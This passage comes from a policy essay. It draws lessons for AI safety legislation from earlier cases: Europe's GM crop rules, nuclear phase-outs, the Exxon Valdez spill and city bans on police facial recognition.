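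The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before there was much of a backlash, and California passed a milder law in September 2025 that makes leading developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Binding safety laws can therefore pass without public anger. Congress may still need that anger before it gives an agency the power to block a model, but this hasn't been tested.

The critics are right that the American backlash has mostly aimed at something other than how companies test and release AI models. None of the 49 local votes on data centres would have made a company test a model or delay its use. But a misdirected backlash can still produce a useful institution. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, yet it led Europe to set up an independent food safety authority. Even so, governments kept blocking genetically modified crops that the authority had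 found safe. If AI follows that pattern, a regulator could get strong powers but have little influence over how politicians use them.

### Design choices that earlier cases support

People who want to shape AI law after a disaster have reason to draft their bill beforehand, because lawmakers tend to use whatever is ready. Germany had an old nuclear phase-out timetable when the Fukushima accident happened, and Congress had a long-delayed oil-spill bill when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. City councils could copy the ACLU's model ban on facial recognition. The evidence that a ready draft shapes the law is fairly strong, but the evidence that it makes the law better is much weaker, since supporters of a bad bill can prepare too.

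**Limits should cover results obtained from others.** Police in San Francisco and Austin got around their bans by asking other agencies to run face searches, and some other cities' bans permitted outside matches. Similarly, an AI developer subject to a limit should not be able to escape it by renting a model from a contractor or training one through a foreign subsidiary. This choice has the strongest support of any here, because the same evasion turned up in several cities. But San Francisco's law already covered outside searches and detectives requested them anyway, so a limit also needs an inspector with access to records.

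**Laws should have a scheduled review rather than an expiry date.** California's moratorium on face matching in body cameras expired on schedule, while Vermont's moratorium, which has no end date, is still in force. A review is also a chance to loosen rules that no longer make sense. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began doing this only after utilities had given up ordering plants. The evidence against automatic expiry is moderate and comes from few cases. No case here shows that scheduled reviews lead to better rules, though they would partly address Barnett's worry about pauses that never end.

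Governments that restrict a technology should measure where the restricted activity goes. There is strong evidence that it moves, since Europe imports GM soya, coal replaced much of Germany's nuclear power, and detectives sent pictures to the next suburb. Whether measuring the movement helps is almost untested, because few governments have tried it. Maine does require agencies to log the face searches they run for local police. New York could record where the developers turned away by its pause build instead, and whether they burn more gas there. A limit on the public release of advanced AI might lead companies to keep their strongest models to themselves, so governments could track how much computing power companies use for internal research.
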